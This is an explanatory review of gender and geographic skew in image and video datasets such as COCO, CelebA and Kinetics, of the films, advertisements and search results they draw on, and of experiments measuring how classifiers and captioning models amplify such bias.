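An image's average colour, which is only three numbers, gives some information about whether the person in it is labelled male or female. Meister and colleagues think this is because many pictures of men show grassy sports fields, while many pictures of women are close-ups, often of people with lighter skin. Skateboards, ties and snowboards were the objects most strongly associated with men, and hair driers, handbags and teddy bears with women. The poses that the classifier rated most male were small and active, while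 those it rated most female were large and still. On average, people labelled female filled 18% of the image, compared with 13% for people labelled male.

With a rectangle over the person, the classifier still scored 70.8% on COCO and 63.1% on Open Images, so the rest of the picture also contains many clues to gender. These results are a problem for a popular approach to fairness, which tries to keep a model from learning about gender by hiding it. Some methods cover the person in the image, and others train the model to discard whatever reveals gender. Both assume that the rest of the picture is neutral.

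Hiding the clues as well would remove much of the image. Meister and colleagues retrained a published method that learns which pixels to remove, and found that 77% of the removed pixels were in the background. On average, it blanked out a fifth of the background. A model can't recognise handbags that have been removed from the image. Removing a few telling objects wouldn't be enough either, since a classifier given only the presence or absence of 10 randomly chosen types of object still scored 58%. Meister and colleagues recommend methods that explicitly take gender into account, and tests that report results for women and men separately.

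The case against hiding gender is strong, though some of the scores are modest. An AUC of 58% is reliably but only slightly better than guessing, and a model trained for another task might never use such a weak cue. The COCO labels also come from captions, so the background may predict some labels only because caption writers used it to guess gender. Such guessing probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because the background still predicted gender in Open Images, where annotators were told to consider the whole person and avoid stereotypes.

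### "Attractive" in CelebA

Annotators' judgments of people can also skew a dataset. CelebA has 202,599 celebrity portraits, each with 40 yes-or-no labels, including "Male" and "Attractive", the second of which records an opinion. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026) examines whether the same features count for or against women and men alike. Women in CelebA are labelled "Attractive" more often than men, so a simple count would suggest that the labels favour women.

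Park and He first grouped the other 39 labels into seven bundles according to how often they occur together. The largest has 16 labels, including "Young", make-up, jewellery, smiling and high cheekbones. Another has 14, including "Male", grey hair, baldness, facial hair, a double chin, glasses and neckties. These can be called the youthful bundle and the older bundle, although neither is only about age. The remaining five are small, and two of them contain a single label each ("Pale Skin" and "Wearing Hat").

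They then assigned each portrait to the bundle for which it had the largest share of the labels. A portrait with 8 of the 16 youthful labels and 3 of the 14 older ones scores 50% and 21%, so it goes into the youthful bundle. But any portrait of someone in a hat scores 100% for the hat bundle and normally goes there, however young or old the person looks.

The next step was a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of receiving the label. Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so a 75% chance is odds of 3. A basic version would estimate one effect for being a man and one for belonging to the older bundle, and would assume that the older bundle costs women and men the same. Park and He added interaction terms, which let the cost differ. For these two bundles, their result is

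log odds of "Attractive" = 1.08 − 3.85 (if older bundle) − 2.01 (if a man) + 2.57 (if both).

The last number is the interaction term. For a woman in the older bundle, the sum is 1.08 − 3.85, or −2.77, which means a 5.9% chance of the label. For a man in the same bundle, it is −2.21, or 9.9%. If the older bundle lowered the sum for men as much as it does for women, the sum for men would be −4.78, and fewer than 1% of them would have the label.

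| | Youthful bundle | Older bundle | Fall in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women labelled "Attractive" | 74.7% | 5.9% | by a factor of 47 |
| Men labelled "Attractive" | 28.4% | 9.9% | by a factor of 3.6 |

Men receive the label more often than women in only one of the seven bundles, the older one. Among the other bundles, brown hair and bangs go with lower odds of the label for women and higher odds for men, compared with the youthful bundle. Hats go with lower odds for both, but the drop is larger for women.

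The main weakness is that the older bundle contains very few women, so the 13-fold difference between the two falls is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 28. Because the bundle includes "Male", Park and He repeated the grouping without that label. The pattern remained, but only 255 of the 21,030 portraits in the new bundle showed women. Those women may also have different features from the men they are compared with, for example glasses and a double chin rather than a moustache.

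Facial hair and neckties are ordinary for men but unusual for women, and the reverse is true of make-up and earrings. A woman in the older bundle therefore departs from the norm for her gender as well as being older, and the regression can't show which of the two lowers her odds. The result fits the double standard that media scholars have described, in which ageing harms women's standing more than men's, but it doesn't show that annotators would have judged a man and a woman of the same age and style differently.

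Models trained on these labels learned related patterns. Park and He trained one to predict "Attractive" from the other labels, and it was right 79% of the time. In separate models for each gender, the "Chubby" label made an "Attractive" prediction less likely for women but had a neutral or slightly positive effect for men, while smiling made it more likely for women and less likely for men. Another model, which used the photographs, was most accurate for older men, at 92%. Few older men are labelled "Attractive", however, so a model could score well on this group by nearly always predicting "no". Even a model that matched the labels perfectly would reproduce any double standard in them.

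### Where the pictures come from

Geography is harder to audit than gender because most photographs carry no reliable record of where they were taken. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025), which introduced FHIBE, lists geographic estimates for COCO, MIAP and FACET. FACET is a set of about 32,000 images for testing whether vision systems treat groups equally.

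| Share of images | COCO | FACET | MIAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3.0% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Asia and Oceania | 11.4% | 36.2% | 14.3% |
| Europe | 34.2% | 49.8% | 36.2% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3.1% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| North America | 48.3% | 7.7% | 42.8% |
| High-income countries | 89.1% | 54.0% | 87.5% |
| Middle-income countries | 10.5% | 45.0% | 12.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

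Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but at most 3% of the images in any of the three datasets. FACET has a much larger share of images from Asia and from middle-income countries than the other two, which shows that the source of the pictures matters, but its share from Africa is no larger. In FHIBE, which used paid participants recruited around the world, 44.7% of the images come from Africa.

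The estimates are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Xiang and colleagues took them from *Segment Anything* (2023), which reports the same percentages for larger collections. The figures given for MIAP describe all of Open Images, and those given for FACET describe SA-1B, a set of 11 million licensed photographs. MIAP and FACET may have a different mix. For COCO, Flickr provides locations for only some of the images, and these may not be typical of the rest.

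Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, used captions instead. They took images of 20 common subjects, such as houses and flags, from three web-scale datasets and used a language model to match places named in the English captions to countries. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the matched images, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. A country's share correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.82). Language explains part of the skew, since South America's share rose to 26.4% in the Spanish captions of one dataset. The method misses every image whose caption names no place, and people may be more likely to name a place when it seems exotic to them.

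Recent audits have found gaps even in datasets built to be diverse. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) reports that FairFace and UTKFace, the most inclusive of the five face datasets it compares, have gaps in their coverage of very young people, people over 70 and Southeast Asians. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) finds few darker skin tones in any of the face datasets it covers, including those for testing fairness.

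### From composition to effects

All of these audits measure a dataset's composition, meaning who is in it, with what, and under which labels. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026), an audit of another web-scale dataset, treats composition separately from the behaviour of trained models. This separation is useful because the effect of a skew depends partly on the task. *Segment Anything* also introduced a model that outlines objects in photographs, and tested it on the people in MIAP because earlier work had found too few women in datasets for such tasks. When the model was given one point on a person as a guide, its outlines overlapped the correct ones by 54.4% for people who looked feminine and 55.7% for people who looked masculine, a difference within the margin of error. The same model showed signs of a gender difference when it outlined clothing.

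Prabhu and Birhane looked at the 25 ImageNet categories with the most people in the training images relative to the validation images, which are set aside for checking a model. Two standard classifiers were less accurate on these categories than on the rest. The mismatch in people may have caused the lower accuracy, or the objects in those categories may be harder to recognise. To find out which, someone would have to change the number of people in the training images, keep everything else the same, and retrain the classifiers.

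## Film, advertising, stock footage and video datasets

An audit of a finished dataset can't show where its skew came from. The source material may already have been skewed, or the people who selected and labelled the pictures may have added to the skew. Several large studies have measured skew in the source material, mainly films, advertisements and Google image results for the names of occupations.

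### Films and advertisements

The Geena Davis Institute on Gender in Media, a research and advocacy group that the actor Geena Davis launched, used Google's software to analyse more than 2.7 million videos that advertisers had uploaded to YouTube between January 2015 and March 2019. According to Davis, female characters had 44% of the screen time and 40% of the speaking time, and these shares varied widely by type of advertiser.

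| Advertising sector | Women's screen time | Women's speaking time |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 58% | 54% |
| Consumer packaged goods | 55% | 52% |
| Health care | 52% | 49% |
| Education and government | 33% | 26% |
| Business and industrial | 29% | 21% |
| Automotive | 28% | 24% |

These advertisements would give a model many training examples of women, but few of women beside cars or machinery. In every sector, women also had a smaller share of the speech than of the screen time, a difference that still frames from the videos would not capture.

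In the most-viewed advertisements, which the institute examined more closely, women were more often shown in kitchens, shopping or cleaning, and in revealing clothes, while men were more often shown driving, working or outdoors. Across the whole collection, male characters were on average four years older than female characters.

These percentages describe what people watched, so a popular advertisement presumably counts for more than a little-watched one. A dataset builder who downloads every video once would get a different mix. Davis also reports that advertisements with at least as many women as men drew 30% more views, and takes this as a sign of demand for inclusive advertising. The difference could also arise because women appear most in advertisements for shops and household goods, and those advertisers may pay for more views.

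Films show women less than advertisements do. In the 100 top family films in the United States, the institute counted two male leads for every female one, and male characters appeared and spoke twice as often as female characters. *Algorithmic Gender Bias and Audiovisual Data* (Gutierrez, 2021) cites a similar figure for popular films, where 31% of speaking characters were female. In children's television, however, female characters had 55% of screen time and 50% of speaking time. Female roles in film rose steadily over a century, according to work by Kagan and colleagues cited in *Beyond the spotlight*, a study of film reviews.

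*Boys don't cry (or kiss or dance)* (Martinez, Somandepalli and Narayanan, 2022), a University of Southern California study, examined what film characters do, which screen time doesn't measure. The researchers extracted 1.2 million sentences of stage description from 912 film scripts dating from 1909 to 2013. They trained a language model to find the action in each sentence, the character who performs it (the agent) and the character it is done to (the patient). In "Anna pushes Tom", Anna is the agent and Tom is the patient. They then used cast lists, first names and pronouns to assign the characters' genders.

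Male characters outnumbered female ones by two to one. Martinez and colleagues also conclude from their counts that men have more agency, but the difference is smaller than their wording suggests. Among characters labelled male or female, women were 32.2% of the agents (those who act) and 33.7% of the patients (those acted upon). With more than a million mentions, this gap of about 1.5 percentage points is statistically clear, but it is small compared with the shortage of women in both roles.

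The verbs give stronger evidence. After allowing for genre and how common each verb is, Martinez and colleagues found 378 actions whose frequency depended on the agent's gender. *Lights, Camera…Stereotypes?* (Levin, 2022), USC's own summary, lists some of the patterns. Male characters seldom sob or cry, and two men rarely kiss, dance or hug. Other characters are more likely to look at or kidnap women, but more likely to shoot men. Some of these patterns held across the decades.

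The labels behind these results contain errors. In a check of 400 names, the rules for gender identified 67% of the female names and 63% of the male ones, so the shortage of women doesn't seem to result from the rules overlooking them. The model was much better at finding agents than patients (F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, of 90 and 73 out of 100), so findings about what happens to women are less certain than those about what women do. Some stereotypes lie in the plot, and counting verbs or frames would miss them. In *The Cinderella Complex*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) analysed thousands of film synopses and scripts and found that female characters depend on male ones for their happiness.

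### Stock photographs and image search

In 2014 the stock agency Getty Images created a catalogue of women at work to counter the usual stereotypes (Langston, 2015). Getty and its partner, the Lean In Foundation, argued that existing stock photographs showed working women as sidelined, sexualised or in supporting roles, according to *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015). This is a criticism from within the industry, not a count of photographs. Studies of image search come closer to a count, but their results mix stock photographs with pictures from many other sites.

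Kay, Matuszek and Munson downloaded the top 100 Google images for each of 96 occupations in July 2013 and had three crowd workers label the people in each picture. They kept 45 occupations with reliable labels. They excluded "hairdresser" because most pictures also showed a client, and "firefighter" because the workers agreed on only 64% of the pictures. Many of the firefighter pictures showed dark silhouettes, which some workers labelled male anyway.

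They then compared each occupation's pictures with US labour statistics. They first tested whether the pictures exaggerate gender imbalances, so that an occupation with 75% men has more than 75% men in its pictures. The evidence for this was weak, with a curve that allowed for exaggeration fitting the data somewhat better than one that didn't (p = 0.06). They found stronger evidence that women are underrepresented in the pictures across occupations. For an occupation with equal numbers of women and men, their model gives log odds of −0.26 that a picture shows a woman, or 43.5% women (95% confidence interval 38.9% to 48.2%), which the paper rounds to "about 45%".

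The two tendencies add up in occupations dominated by men and roughly cancel out in those dominated by women. Chief executives are an extreme case. Langston reports that women make up 27% of actual chief executives but 11% of those in the pictures.

Crowd workers also rated people of an occupation's usual gender as slightly more professional, competent and trustworthy, and less inappropriate. It's unclear whether the pictures differed in quality or the raters were applying their own stereotypes. Kay, Matuszek and Munson also asked participants to pick a picture for a business presentation, and the participants tended to choose one showing the usual gender. This tendency remained after the analysis accounted for those ratings. A person who selects pictures by eye may therefore add to the skew already in the search results.

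Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, repeated the exercise on a far larger scale. They took all 3,495 words for kinds of people in WordNet, from "neighbour" to "carpenter", and collected the top 100 Google images for each in August 2020. Some 6,400 crowd workers labelled the faces. Each category received a score from −1 (all faces female) to 1 (all male), which converts to a percentage as follows:

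share of men = (1 + score) ÷ 2.

The researchers could match 685 occupations to official US figures for 2019. The average score was 0.15 in the pictures, or 57.5% men, and 0.08 in the official figures, or 54% men. The pictures therefore overrepresented men by 3.5 percentage points, less than the paper's title might suggest. The average also hides exaggeration in opposite directions, since too many male bankers and too many female nurses would partly cancel out.

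The title refers mainly to a comparison with text. Across 2,986 categories, the average score was 0.14 in Google's images and 0.03 in a set of Google News articles. The text score measures how closely a word is associated with words such as "he" or "she", which is a different kind of quantity from the image score. The raw text scores ran only from −0.42 ("chairwoman") to 0.33 ("guy"), and Guilbeault and colleagues stretched them to fill the range from −1 to 1 before comparing. They report the same result with other scaling methods, but the comparison with official statistics is easier to interpret because both sides are shares of people.

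The pictures came most often from personal blogs, followed by business, news and stock-photo sites. The study doesn't score stock photographs separately, so it can't show whether they are more or less skewed than the other pictures.

Both teams also tested how such pictures affect viewers. In the 2015 study, altered search results accounted for about 7% of participants' later estimates of how many women work in an occupation. In the 2024 study, 423 people searched for occupations or for unrelated things. Those who had searched for pictures of occupations linked occupations to one gender slightly more strongly than those who had searched for text, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. These effects on viewers may not carry over to a model trained on the same pictures.

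### Younger women, older men

The age gap that Davis reports for advertisements also appears in many other kinds of photographs and videos. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from search results and from datasets that researchers use to train face-analysis systems.

| Source | Images | Difference between women and men |
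|---|---|---|
| Celebrities on IMDb, a film database | 451,562 | Women 6.5 years younger |
| Celebrities in Google Images (the CACD dataset) | 149,889 | Women 5.4 years younger |
| Faces from across the web (the UTK dataset) | 24,106 | Women 5.1 years younger |
| Celebrities on Wikipedia | 57,972 | Women 3.3 years younger |
| Celebrities in YouTube videos (the CelebV-HQ dataset) | 35,666 | 33% of women and 20% of men labelled "young" |

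A possible tendency to underestimate women's ages can't explain the age gap between female and male celebrities on IMDb and Wikipedia, because their ages come from published biographies and dated photographs. The gap probably reflects whom the entertainment industry hires and promotes. For the ordinary Google searches, by contrast, crowd workers estimated the ages. They placed women about a third of an age group below men, on a scale with groups such as 25–34 and 35–54.

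Guilbeault and colleagues used the US census as a baseline, which shows no clear age difference between women and men in the workforce. In production and service industries, women were older than men in every census year examined, yet Google's pictures showed the men as older. This is one of the few cases where pictures reverse a real difference instead of exaggerating it. The researchers also report that the age gap grows with an occupation's status, but the correlation is very weak (0.08), so status explains less than 1% of the variation.

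### Which of these media reach the datasets

Some of the ways this material enters datasets are documented. Labeled Faces in the Wild, an early, widely used face dataset, consists of news photographs, and YouTube Faces consists of video clips of the same people. Both have the age gap. *FIBER* (Castro, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lists several video-understanding datasets that use films or television, including MovieQA, MovieNet and TVQA. Stock photographs enter through web crawls, as Kneschke's lawsuit showed, and pass the CLIP filter more often than pictures from other kinds of site.

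Estimates of how much of the skew reaches datasets by these routes are mostly inference. Davis's advertisements and the USC scripts are samples of a medium, and neither study compared them with the contents of a training dataset. It seems reasonable to expect about twice as many men as women in a dataset of film clips, unless its builders chose the clips for balance. There is much less reason to expect this ratio in a dataset of amateur videos. Gutierrez argued in 2021 that film, advertising and music videos feed biased algorithms, but presented this as a research programme and noted that scholars had yet to explore it.

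### The gender check in Kinetics

Kinetics is mostly amateur video. The 2017 edition has 306,245 clips, each from a different YouTube video, so the number of clips is reasonably close to the number of performances by different people. In the older dataset UCF-101, by contrast, seven clips show the same person brushing their hair.

Kay and colleagues, who made the dataset, checked the gender balance of all 400 action classes. In 340 of them, either neither gender dominated or they mostly couldn't determine gender, for example because the clips showed only hands. The remaining 60 included "shaving beard" and "dunking basketball", which were mostly male, and "filling eyebrows" and "cheerleading", which were mostly female. They found little evidence of classifier bias in these 60 classes, and gave hammer throwing as a second example besides poker.

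The 340 classes in the first result include both classes with a mixture of women and men and classes in which nobody could judge gender. Kay and colleagues don't give the size of either group, so the number of balanced classes is unknown. They also give no threshold for "dominated" and no overall share of women. A class with men in 65 of every 100 clips might well have counted as not dominated, and if most classes were like that, Kinetics would be nearly as skewed as COCO.

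Small numbers limit the second result. The paper doesn't report how many clips produced the perfect score for women playing poker, but each class has 100 test clips. If ten of the poker clips showed women, a classifier that recognises only 74% of such clips would still get all ten right about one time in twenty. The examples also cover only missed actions, so they don't show whether the classifier raises false alarms, such as labelling a woman on a basketball court as a cheerleader. Because the test clips came from the same searches as the training clips, a familiar setting could reveal the action in both.

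The same check found one clear exception, for age. Most clips of "crying" show babies, and the classifier misclassified many of the clips of older people crying. This suggests that a classifier can learn who usually performs an action, at least when few objects or movements help identify the action. Kay and colleagues called their analysis preliminary and left a thorough one to future work with social scientists. Later researchers have run controlled tests on models trained on Kinetics.

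Kinetics also has a documented link to image search, because the classifiers that located each action in its video were trained on pictures that Google's users had favoured. If users favour pictures that match a stereotype, as Kay, Matuszek and Munson found for occupations, the classifiers might be more likely to select moments showing people who fit it. The makers of Kinetics doubted that the classifiers narrowed the selection much, since the video's title had already determined the action and each clip contains hundreds of other frames. Their argument is plausible for a video with one performer, but less so when several people take turns.

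### Men and women in video captions

Captions offer another way to estimate who appears in a video dataset. Castro and colleagues built FIBER, a test of video understanding, from 28,000 captioned YouTube clips of about ten seconds each. They removed one noun phrase from every caption, and a model has to fill the gap using the clip. In "A boy is trying to comb his hair while ____ dries it", acceptable answers include "friend" and "his sister".

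Of the phrases Castro and colleagues removed, 10.9% contained male words such as "man" or "he" and 6.2% contained female ones. About 64% of the gendered phrases were therefore male, close to the proportions in the image datasets. For the test material, they also asked new annotators to watch the clips and suggest further answers. The gap narrowed slightly, to 9.1% against 5.9%, and gender-neutral words became a little more common.

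They suspect that both the clips and the annotators contributed to the imbalance. The second round of answers can't distinguish these causes, because the annotators saw the rest of the caption, where a word such as "his" often reveals the gender. The percentages also count phrases rather than people, so a caption that mentions one man three times has three phrases about him that could be the missing one.

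An imbalance of this kind rewards a model for guessing. A program that always answers "a man", without using the video, fills 16.4% of the gaps in the test set correctly. The most common error of Castro and colleagues' best model was writing "man" where the answer was a woman.

### Where the videos come from

The evidence on countries is more detailed than the evidence on gender. In *AViD Dataset*, Piergiovanni and Ryoo (2020) collected location tags for several video datasets and built a more varied one, AViD. They translated action names into 22 languages and searched for them on sites such as Flickr, Instagram and the Chinese platform Youku. The table also includes HACS, another action dataset that relied on English searches of YouTube.

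| Share of videos | North America | Latin America | Europe | Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 (public tags) | 96.2% | 0.3% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Kinetics-400 (makers' figures) | 59.0% | 3.4% | 21.4% | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| Kinetics-700 (makers' figures) | 56.8% | 7.6% | 19.6% | 11.5% | 1.0% |
| HACS (public tags) | 91.4% | 1.5% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| AViD (public tags) | 32.5% | 18.6% | 19.7% | 20.5% | 8.7% |

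The first two rows describe the same dataset. Piergiovanni and Ryoo used the locations that YouTube makes public, while the Kinetics team had access to YouTube's internal estimates, which draw on several kinds of information. The internal figures are probably more accurate, and by the same reasoning the 91.4% for HACS may be far too high. By either estimate, at most 1% of Kinetics comes from Africa. Searches in Spanish and Portuguese raised the Latin American share of later editions but did little to raise the African or Asian shares.

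This skew coincides with a difference in accuracy. Piergiovanni and Ryoo trained the same type of model on different datasets and tested each version on AViD's videos.

| Training data | North American videos | Rest of the world | African videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 72.8% | 64.5% | 58.4% |
| Kinetics-600 | 73.5% | 65.5% | 59.4% |
| AViD | 75.2% | 73.5% | 71.4% |

The model trained on AViD leads the Kinetics-400 model by 2.4 percentage points on North American videos and by 13 points on African ones. Its training and test videos come from the same collection, which gives it an advantage, but that alone should produce about the same lead in every region. The amount of training data doesn't explain the difference either, since Kinetics-600 has nearly as many clips as AViD, and the model trained on it has almost the same gap between regions as the Kinetics-400 model.

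AViD is less useful for studying gender. Piergiovanni and Ryoo blurred every face to protect privacy, so an auditor would have to judge gender from bodies, clothes and surroundings. They also removed actions that depend on the face, including some in which one gender is most likely to dominate, such as putting on make-up.

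## Experiments that train classifiers on skewed data

Researchers test how a skewed dataset affects a model by training the model on it and comparing the predictions with the labels. Several of these experiments have found bias amplification, where gender is more strongly linked to some activity or object in the predictions than in the training data. The reported amount of amplification depends heavily on the measure, and some models show none.

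### Why a classifier uses gender as a cue

Ordinary training reduces a classifier's average error, so the classifier can learn to use any cue that helps. Suppose a classifier decides whether the person in a picture is cooking. In most pictures, a visible pan or stove is enough to tell, but in 60 of the training pictures, someone stands at a counter with their hands hidden.

| | Cooking | Not cooking |
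|---|---|---|
| Women | 20 | 10 |
| Men | 10 | 20 |

A classifier that ignores gender has to give all 60 pictures the same answer, and it gets 30 wrong. If it answers "cooking" for every woman and "not cooking" for every man, it gets only 20 wrong. Training therefore leads the model to rely on gender, even without gender labels, because it can use cues such as long hair or a dress just as well.

The remaining 20 errors all involve people who depart from the pattern, namely the ten women who aren't cooking and the ten men who are. The predictions are also more skewed than the data. Women make up two thirds of the people cooking in these pictures, but all of the people the classifier labels as cooking. This happens because the classifier has to give one answer per picture, and it gives the more likely one, which is "cooking" for every woman and "not cooking" for every man.

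If these 60 pictures belong to a set of thousands in which the pan is visible, the effect on the whole set is small. The amount of amplification therefore depends partly on how often the other cues fail.

### From 67% to 84%

The claim that vision models amplify gender bias goes back to *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017). The paper used about 60,000 pictures of 212 human activities from imSitu, a dataset that labels each picture with the activity and who or what fills each role in it, such as the cook and the tool. Its model predicted the activity and the roles together. The cook was a woman in 67% of the training pictures of cooking and in 84% of the model's cooking predictions for new pictures.

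Zhao and colleagues score each activity by one gender's share of it:

bias score = pictures of women cooking ÷ (pictures of women cooking + pictures of men cooking).

Amplification is the score in the predictions minus the score in the training data, here 0.84 − 0.67 = 0.17. For the same example, the paper's abstract gives 33% and 68%, which are the gaps between women's and men's shares in the training data and in the predictions. A model that correctly identified the cook's gender in half of the pictures and labelled the cook "woman" in the other half would produce almost the same shift (half of 67% plus half of 100% is 83.5%), though the paper's model may have produced it differently.

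Cooking was an extreme case. The average amplification was 0.050 across imSitu's activities and 0.036 across 66 types of object in COCO. Amplification appeared in 46% of the activities and 66% of the objects. It was strongest where the training data were already skewed, averaging 0.072 for activities that were at least 70% male or 70% female. Men's share of "serving" fell from 40% in the training data to 12% in the predictions, while their share of "tuning" rose from 88% to 100%.

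To reduce the effect, Zhao and colleagues added what they call corpus-level constraints, which apply to all the test pictures at once:

training share − 0.05 ≤ predicted share ≤ training share + 0.05.

The procedure changes how the trained model chooses its answers, without retraining it. The model gives every possible answer a score and picks the highest. If the predictions contain too many women cooking, the program subtracts a small penalty from the score for that combination and runs the predictions again, for up to 100 rounds. This changes the predictions only for pictures where "man cooking" was a close second.

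On the final test pictures, average bias amplification fell from 0.042 to 0.025 for activities and from 0.040 to 0.021 for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. Men's share of the cooking predictions rose only from 16% to 20%, compared with 33% in the training data. The method also needs a large batch of pictures with the same gender mix as the training data, so it doesn't suit a product that handles one photograph at a time.

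### Does gender change the activity, or the activity the gender?

In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) re-examined the COCO predictions that Zhao and colleagues had released. The original measure treats an object as male-leaning if men appear in more than half of its pictures. Men's overall share in COCO is 71%, so most objects pass this test, including ovens, with 56% men. Relative to that overall share, ovens lean towards women. The model cut men's share of the oven predictions by ten percentage points, which strengthened the link between ovens and women, but the original measure counted this as a reduction in bias.

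The model also predicted "man" too often overall, for 75.6% of the pictures instead of 71.2%. Because the measure counts 87% of the objects as male-leaning, this excess shows up as amplification for most of them. Wang and Russakovsky raised the score the model needed to answer "man" until it predicted men at the right overall rate. Average amplification then fell from 0.040 to 0.001, well below the 0.021 achieved with the constraints. The original COCO average therefore mostly reflects a general lean towards "man". The near-zero average after the adjustment doesn't rule out strong links between gender and particular objects, because increases and decreases cancel out.

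The original measure also can't show whether gender is skewing the predicted object or the object is skewing the predicted gender. With keyboards, the object was skewing the predicted gender, which a better keyboard detector wouldn't have fixed. Men appeared in 70% of the keyboard pictures, but the model predicted "man" for 78% of them. It predicted keyboards in only 0.20% of pictures of men, when the correct figure was 0.32%. The original measure compares the 70% with men's 83% share of the model's keyboard predictions, which wrongly suggests that the model predicted keyboards too often for men.

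Wang and Russakovsky's directional measure calculates the two effects separately. With the vertical bar meaning "given", the change for each pair of a gender and an activity (or object) is

- gender to activity: Δ = P(predicted activity | gender) − P(activity | gender)
- activity to gender: Δ = P(predicted gender | activity) − P(gender | activity).

The measure is the average of these changes over all pairs:

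amplification = (1 ÷ number of pairs) × sum of (s × Δ),

where s is +1 if the gender and the activity occur together more often than chance predicts, and −1 otherwise. In the invented counter pictures, the classifier predicts cooking for 100% of the women, although 67% are cooking, so Δ is 0.33. For men, it predicts 0% instead of 33%, and the change of −0.33 becomes positive because men and cooking occur together less often than chance. The gender-to-activity amplification is therefore 0.33.

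The direction of the bias matters because the remedies differ. A system that writes "person" instead of "man" or "woman" predicts no gender, so an activity can't change the predicted gender, but the system can still label a woman as cooking because she is a woman. Wang and Russakovsky demonstrated the difference by training models on COCO while hiding the people in the images to varying degrees.

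| The person in the picture | Original measure | Gender to object | Object to gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully visible | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.027 |
| Partly hidden by noise | 0.014 | −0.004 | 0.043 |
| Fully hidden | 0.019 | −0.005 | 0.049 |

Hiding people increases the bias by the original measure. The directional figures show that gender then affects the predicted objects less, as one would hope, but the model relies more on the objects to predict gender. Even when people were fully visible, the effect of gender on the predicted objects was too small to distinguish from zero.

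A score of zero shows only that a model's predictions follow the labels, not that the model is fair. A model that fully reproduces the stereotypes in its training data can score zero. The score is also calculated as if the labels were correct, including any gender labels that are based on guesses.

### Captions that call women men

People and captioning models can avoid specifying gender by writing "person". In *Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), a standard captioning model trained on COCO often got women's gender wrong.

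| Model | Women: right | Women: wrong | Women: neutral word | Men: right | Men: wrong | Men: neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.3% | 34.1% | 19.6% | 75.1% | 4.2% | 20.7% |
| Trained on equal numbers | 47.7% | 33.8% | 18.5% | 75.9% | 4.4% | 19.7% |
| Equalizer | 57.4% | 13.0% | 29.6% | 59.0% | 4.6% | 36.4% |

When the standard model used a gendered word for a woman, it was wrong 42% of the time, compared with 5% for men. Repeating pictures of women in the training data until both genders were equally common barely helped. Burns and colleagues suggest this was because the genders were still unequally represented in pictures of particular objects, such as umbrellas.

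They also tested which part of a picture the gender word depended on by blanking out one small square at a time and recording how much the probability of "man" or "woman" fell. In the standard model, the most influential square lay on the person in 43% of pictures and elsewhere in the other 57%. A square chosen at random would lie on the person 21% of the time.

The captions lean towards "man" in general, and also towards the gender typical of an object. Among captions that mention an umbrella and a person, 40% of those written by humans use a female word, compared with 64% of the standard model's. In kitchens, however, human captions mentioned 0.95 women for every man, while the model's mentioned only 0.59. A stereotype linking women with kitchens should have raised the ratio, so the general lean towards "man" seems to have outweighed it.

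Burns and colleagues' model, Equalizer, adds two penalties during training. The first applies when the person's outline is filled in with a plain colour, and it penalises the model for still giving "man" or "woman" a higher probability than the other. The second applies when the person is visible, and it penalises the model for giving the wrong gender word a high probability relative to the right one. Errors on women fell by more than half, partly because the model wrote neutral words more often. A changed gender mix also affected Equalizer less than the standard model. On a test set with equal numbers of women and men, the standard model's overall error rate rose from 12.8% to 19.3%, while Equalizer's rose from 7.0% to 8.1%.

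Wang and Russakovsky found that this correction could introduce errors elsewhere in the caption. For a picture of someone in water with a baby elephant, Equalizer corrected "man" to "woman" but also wrongly described her as wearing a bikini. The model made fewer errors from inferring gender from the scene, but more from letting gender influence how it described the rest of the picture.

### Leakage from balanced data

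All these models predicted gender in some form, but most products that tag objects or activities don't. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) tests whether the tags reveal gender anyway. It measures leakage, which is how accurately a separate classifier can guess a person's gender from the labels alone. The test uses equal numbers of women and men, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. The classifier guessed correctly 68% of the time from COCO's own object labels, because labels such as "handbag" and "skateboard" give some information about gender.

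To test whether a model amplifies the gender leakage already in the labels, Wang and colleagues randomly flip true labels until they contain about as many errors as the model's predictions, then compare the leakage from the two. Random errors remove information about gender, so an unbiased model with the same error rate should leak no more than the flipped labels do. Wang and colleagues count any leakage beyond that as amplification.

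They then removed pictures until each label occurred about equally often with women and men, and trained new models on the rest.

| Training data | True labels | Labels with random errors | Model's output | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.72% | 60.53% | 70.46% | 9.93 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.15% | 52.85% | 63.22% | 10.37 |
| imSitu, original | 68.26% | 56.46% | 76.93% | 20.47 |
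| imSitu, balanced | 53.99% | 53.20% | 74.83% | 21.63 |

After balancing, the labels revealed almost nothing about gender, but the models' output still revealed more than the labels did, and the gap was as large as before. Wang and colleagues think the cause is unlabelled content in the pictures. For example, women and men might cook equally often in a dataset, but children might often be present when people cook and also appear more often with women. A model that treats children as a sign of cooking will then label too many women as cooking. This fits the finding by Meister and colleagues that gender cues appear throughout a picture, even in its average colour.

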